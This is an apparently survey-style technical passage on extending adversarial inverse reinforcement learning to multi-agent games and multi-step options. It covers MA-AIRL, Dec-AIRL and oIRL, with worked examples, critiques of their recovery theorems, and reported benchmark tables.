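AIRL's recovery theorem assumes a single demonstrator who faces fixed dynamics and chooses each action based only on the current state. When several agents act at once, the dynamics each one faces depend on the others' choices. When an agent follows a skill for many steps, its actions depend on the skill as well as the state. Researchers have adapted AIRL to both cases, but the theorem does not automatically carry over.

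### A partner is part of the dynamics

Two robots are carrying a table towards a wall with two doors. They choose a door at the same moment, and each receives a reward of 1 if they choose the same one and 0 otherwise. If the partner takes action b with probability ν(b|s), the first robot in effect faces the dynamics and reward

T_ν(s′|s,a) = Σ_b ν(b|s) T(s′|s,a,b)

r_ν(s,a) = Σ_b ν(b|s) r(s,a,b).

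Replacing the partner changes ν and therefore the dynamics, even if the building and the table stay the same.

*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) shows that the single-agent theory can recover only r_ν, the reward averaged over the partner's actions. Suppose two robots each choose a door, and the first gets a reward of 1 if they choose the same one and 0 otherwise. If the partner goes left half the time, both doors have an average reward of 0.5 and the first robot chooses evenly. It would do so whatever the bonus for choosing the same door, so a reward of zero everywhere fits its behaviour perfectly. With a new partner that goes left 90 per cent of the time, the true reward for going left is on average 0.8 higher than for going right. A soft-optimal robot then goes left 69 per cent of the time, but the zero reward still predicts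 50 per cent.

A state-only reward avoids the averaging, but the premise of deterministic dynamics usually fails. Even if the two agents' actions together determine the next state, T_ν is random when the partner's actions vary. The exact condition of Cao and colleagues must then hold for the transition probabilities under this particular partner. If the state after the choice records only whether the robots are together, a partner that chooses each option with equal probability makes being together as uncontrollable as the storm in the earlier example.

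### An equilibrium in place of an optimum

Because the partner is also choosing, each robot's optimal policy depends on the other's. Game theorists therefore replace optimality with equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. The robots carrying the table have three such equilibria: both go left, both go right, or both choose at random. Song, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, name multiple equilibria as one of the main obstacles to imitating several agents.

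Observing one equilibrium can reveal very little about the agents' rewards. Freihaut and Ramponi use the stag hunt, in which two hunters do well if both hunt stag, but either can hunt hare without the other's help. If both always hunt stag, we learn that neither gains by switching to hare alone, but nothing about the rewards they would get if both hunted hare.

Noisy choices reveal more about the rewards. In Freihaut and Ramponi's numerical version, the hunters get 3 each for a joint stag hunt, 1 each if both hunt hare, and 0 otherwise. One hunter is half as consistent as the other and hunts stag 78 per cent of the time, while the other does so 89 per cent of the time. If we know how consistent each hunter is and that both have the same rewards, their choices give two different equations, which recover the gain from joining a stag hunter (3) and from joining a hare hunter (1). If the hunters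 were equally consistent and behaved identically, the two equations would be the same.

*Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) introduced MA-AIRL and the equilibrium it uses, the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium (LSBRE).

1. Start with any action for each agent.
2. Let the agents take turns to revise their actions. Agent i picks a_i with probability proportional to exp(λ r_i(a_i, a_−i)), where a_−i are the others' current actions and λ measures how consistent the agents are.
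3. Repeat until the distribution of joint actions stops changing. That distribution is the equilibrium.

With λ = 1, each table carrier picks its partner's current door with probability e/(e + 1) = 0.731, so the pair ends up at the same door 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if they chose independently and evenly. The LSBRE therefore assumes that agents can coordinate, and the log-odds of their matching give the reward, since log(0.731/0.269) = 1.

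For longer tasks, the construction starts at the last step and works backwards, replacing r_i with a soft value Q_i that includes future reward and entropy. With λ = 1, the revision rule gives

log π_i(a_i|a_−i,s) = Q_i(s,a) − V_i(s,a_−i),

where a is the joint action.

If all agents have the same reward, the final distribution agrees with this rule, but it may not if their rewards conflict. Suppose a chaser gains 1 by choosing the evader's door and the evader gains 1 by choosing a different one. If the evader revises its choice after the chaser in each round, they end up at different doors 73 per cent of the time. An observer who fits the chaser's choices to these outcomes will conclude that the chaser gains 1 by avoiding the evader. Yu, Song and Ermon acknowledge that the rule and the final distribution can disagree. They cite results that the disagreement is small when the rule is learned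 from a large dataset, but in this example the conflicting rewards cause it.

### One discriminator for each agent

MA-AIRL gives each agent its own policy and discriminator:

D_i = exp f_i / (exp f_i + π_i(a_i|s))

f_i = g_i(s,a) + γh_i(s′) − h_i(s).

Each policy trains on the reward log D_i − log(1 − D_i), as in AIRL. The method does not require prior knowledge of which agents are cooperating or competing.

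The joint likelihood of the demonstrations has no convenient formula, so Yu, Song and Ermon replace it with a pseudolikelihood, the product of each agent's probability given the others' actions. Their Theorem 2 states that, with enough demonstrations from an LSBRE, maximising the pseudolikelihood gives the same parameters as maximising the joint likelihood. The proof assumes that the final distribution agrees with the revision rule, and this assumption fails for the chaser and evader.

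Even where Theorem 2 holds, it concerns fitting behaviour and does not identify the reward. Potential shaping of any agent's reward leaves the equilibria unchanged, so each agent's reward has its own shaping ambiguity. Splitting the reward into g_i and h_i does not remove this ambiguity, because g_i can depend on the action.

Making g_i state-only would not alone restore the single-agent proof. Fu and colleagues match the score to r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), but under an LSBRE the value to subtract is V_i(s,a_−i), which depends on the other agents' actions. The term h_i(s) depends only on the state, so it cannot represent this value in general. MA-AIRL keeps the form of the score, replaces the soft-optimal demonstrator with an equilibrium and drops the state-only premise. Its evidence for reward recovery is experimental.

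### How closely the learned rewards match

Yu, Song and Ermon tested MA-AIRL on three simulated tasks with moving particles. In navigation, three agents cooperate to reach three landmarks. In communication, a speaker guides a listener to a landmark. In keep-away, one agent tries to reach its target while an adversary that does not know the target tries to stop it. The demonstrations were 200 episodes of 50 steps each from agents trained on the true rewards.

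*Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports the Pearson correlation between learned and true rewards, which measures how close their relationship is to linear, and the Spearman correlation, which compares only their rankings. The baseline is Song and colleagues' MA-GAIL, which extends GAIL to several agents.

| Task | Pearson, MA-GAIL | Pearson, MA-AIRL | Spearman, MA-GAIL | Spearman, MA-AIRL |
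|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.556 | 0.882 | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Communication | 0.612 | 0.848 | 0.879 | 0.936 |
| Keep-away, agent | 0.497 | 0.720 | 0.424 | 0.534 |
| Keep-away, adversary | 0.392 | 0.667 | 0.653 | 0.907 |

MA-AIRL outperforms MA-GAIL in every comparison. However, MA-GAIL is a weak baseline for this purpose because its discriminator becomes uninformative, as GAIL's does. In navigation, MA-GAIL's correlation started high and fell during training, while MA-AIRL's stayed high. MA-AIRL also imitated the experts better there. Its return was −47.5, compared with −52.8 for MA-GAIL, −43.2 for the experts and −391.3 for random behaviour. In communication, both methods nearly matched the experts.

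The correlations compare total rewards over whole trajectories, where shaping terms largely cancel, so a reward distorted by shaping can still correlate highly with the true one. Yu, Song and Ermon did not use the learned rewards to train new policies with different partners or changed physics.

MA-AIRL also requires a separate reward for every agent, which becomes impractical with many agents. In *Multi-agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Latent Variables*, Gruver, Song and colleagues instead use similarities in agents' behaviour to learn one shared reward for a large and varying number of agents.

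### Learning from more than one partner

If a new partner changes the dynamics an agent faces, observing the agent with several partners should help in the same way as observing it in several environments. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study this in games where a leader, such as a ranger choosing patrol routes, commits to a policy and a soft-optimal follower, such as a poacher, responds. They prove that in some games, no amount of data on the follower's responses to any single fixed leader policy guarantees a reward good enough for planning a new policy.

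The proposed remedy is for the leader to vary its policy, each time choosing the policy expected to reveal most about the follower's reward. After a warm-up, the leader's loss falls in proportion to 1/√K over K interactions, apart from logarithmic factors, and no method can improve on that rate in the hardest games. In a simulated anti-poaching task, the method roughly matched or beat all the alternatives, including several that learned from a known equilibrium. The guarantee covers repeated single-choice games in which rewards are weighted sums of known features. Extending it to games with changing states is an open problem.

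The observer must also know how consistent the players are. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) estimates this together with the reward in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. It assumes that the overall size of the weights that determine the players' values is known. Some assumption about scale is needed because doubling both the rewards and the noise leaves behaviour unchanged.

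### Teams in which nobody sees everything

MA-AIRL's policies use the full state, but a robot working beside a person cannot see everything the person sees. *Dec-AIRL* (Suresh, Gui and Doshi, 2023) therefore uses a decentralised Markov decision process. Each agent's policy receives only the local state that the agent observes, and the local states together make up the full state. A shared value network receives the full state during training, and one discriminator learns a common reward for the team.

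The first test simulated a robot arm feeding a patient, who also moves towards the spoon. Contact anywhere other than the mouth counts as an adverse interaction. The table gives averages over 100 episodes with slightly inaccurate readings of the patient's state. Co-GAIL is an imitation method for human-robot teams.

| Method | Steps to finish | Adverse interactions | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 24.5 | 4 | 148.6 |
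| Dec-AIRL | 35 | 7 | 143.2 |
| MA-AIRL | 131.2 | 12 | 108 |
| Co-GAIL | 164.5 | 19 | 91.4 |

The second task was to sort blemished onions from good ones on a conveyor. Four pairs of people supplied 40 recordings, with about 25,000 joint state-action pairs. Across 2,304 states, the best Dec-AIRL policy led to 27 adverse interactions, such as both workers reaching for an onion at once, compared with 96 for MA-AIRL and 153 for Co-GAIL. A physical robot then sorted onions with a person in five sessions of ten onions. The team found 75 per cent of the blemished onions with Dec-AIRL and 60 per cent with MA-AIRL, while two people found them all. With so few onions, this means the team missed about one more per session with MA-AIRL than with Dec-AIRL.

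These results support giving each policy only the information it will have in use. They provide little evidence about the reward, because the robot ran its trained policy and did not learn a new one. Suresh and colleagues deliberately let the reward depend on actions, citing the strong assumptions that disentangled rewards require, and they offer no recovery theorem. They suggest further reinforcement learning if a human partner behaves differently from those in the demonstrations. Such a partner would change the dynamics, and nothing in the method ensures that the learned reward is robust to that change.

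### Skills that last several steps

An option is a skill that can run for several steps. It has a set of states where it may start, a policy π_ω for choosing actions while it runs, and a probability β_ω(s) of stopping when it reaches state s. When it stops, a higher-level policy over options picks the next one. A robot might have one option for going to a door and another for crossing the room beyond it.

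Henderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *OptionGAN*, had learned a reward and a policy for each option from the states that experts visit, but without separating reward from shaping. Venuto and colleagues (2020), in *oIRL*, added AIRL's separation. Each option has its own discriminator, which contains π_ω and the score

f_ω(s,s′) = g_ω(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The demonstrations need no option labels, because the current policy over options supplies estimates. Training also determines when each option should stop.

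Venuto and colleagues keep three premises of the single-agent theorem: a state-only reward, deterministic dynamics and the decomposability condition. They replace the single soft-optimal policy with one for each option, and conclude that g_ω equals the option's true reward r_ω plus a constant c_ω. Their proof sets the score equal to r_ω(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the value of choosing a new option, so it leaves out the possibility that the current option continues.

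Let Q_ω(s) be the soft value of continuing option ω in state s. After a step to s′, the agent can expect

U_ω(s′) = (1 − β_ω(s′)) Q_ω(s′) + β_ω(s′) V(s′).

A soft-optimal option policy then satisfies log π_ω(a|s) = r_ω(s) + γU_ω(s′) − Q_ω(s). If each option has its own h, the lemma for separating two functions gives

g_ω(s) = r_ω(s) + β_ω(s)[V(s) − Q_ω(s)] + c_ω.

The middle term is an error unless the option never stops or switching is worth no more than continuing. Suppose the option for going to the door stops there half the time. If continuing is worth 2 and switching is worth 5, the learned reward at the door is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 too high, because it includes part of the value of the room beyond. If the room is blocked in the target environment, the reward still attracts the robot to the door.

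The constants also matter more than in AIRL, because if c_ω is higher for one option than for another, an agent that retrains its policy over options can increase its reward by choosing the first option more often. The coverage premise applies to each option separately, as it does to each of PEMIRL's task codes.

### Transfer without retraining

Venuto and colleagues tested transfer by running the trained policy unchanged in the target environment. The table gives average true returns. The big ant has legs twice as long, and the amputated ant has one shortened leg. In the lava task, the gap in a barrier moves from the middle to the right, and in the flower maze a blockade changes.

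| Target | AIRL | Two options | Four options | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big ant | −11.6 | 4.7 | −1.7 | 142.9 |
| Amputated ant | 134.3 | 122.6 | 167.1 | 335.4 |
| Lava crossing | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Flower maze | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| Big ant in a maze | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Amputated ant in a maze | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Big ant pushing a block | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
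| Amputated ant pushing a block | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.86 |

With four options, oIRL beat AIRL on every task, and it gained most on tasks with distinct stages, such as moving a block and then walking to the goal. But most of its scores were far below those of agents trained on the true reward, and nobody trained a new policy on g_ω. Like the skill transfer results for MH-AIRL, the multi-task method of Chen, Tamboli and colleagues, these results are evidence that policies built from options adapt better. They do not test whether oIRL recovers the reward, and the two walking tasks would be poor tests of that because their true reward again includes a penalty on actions.
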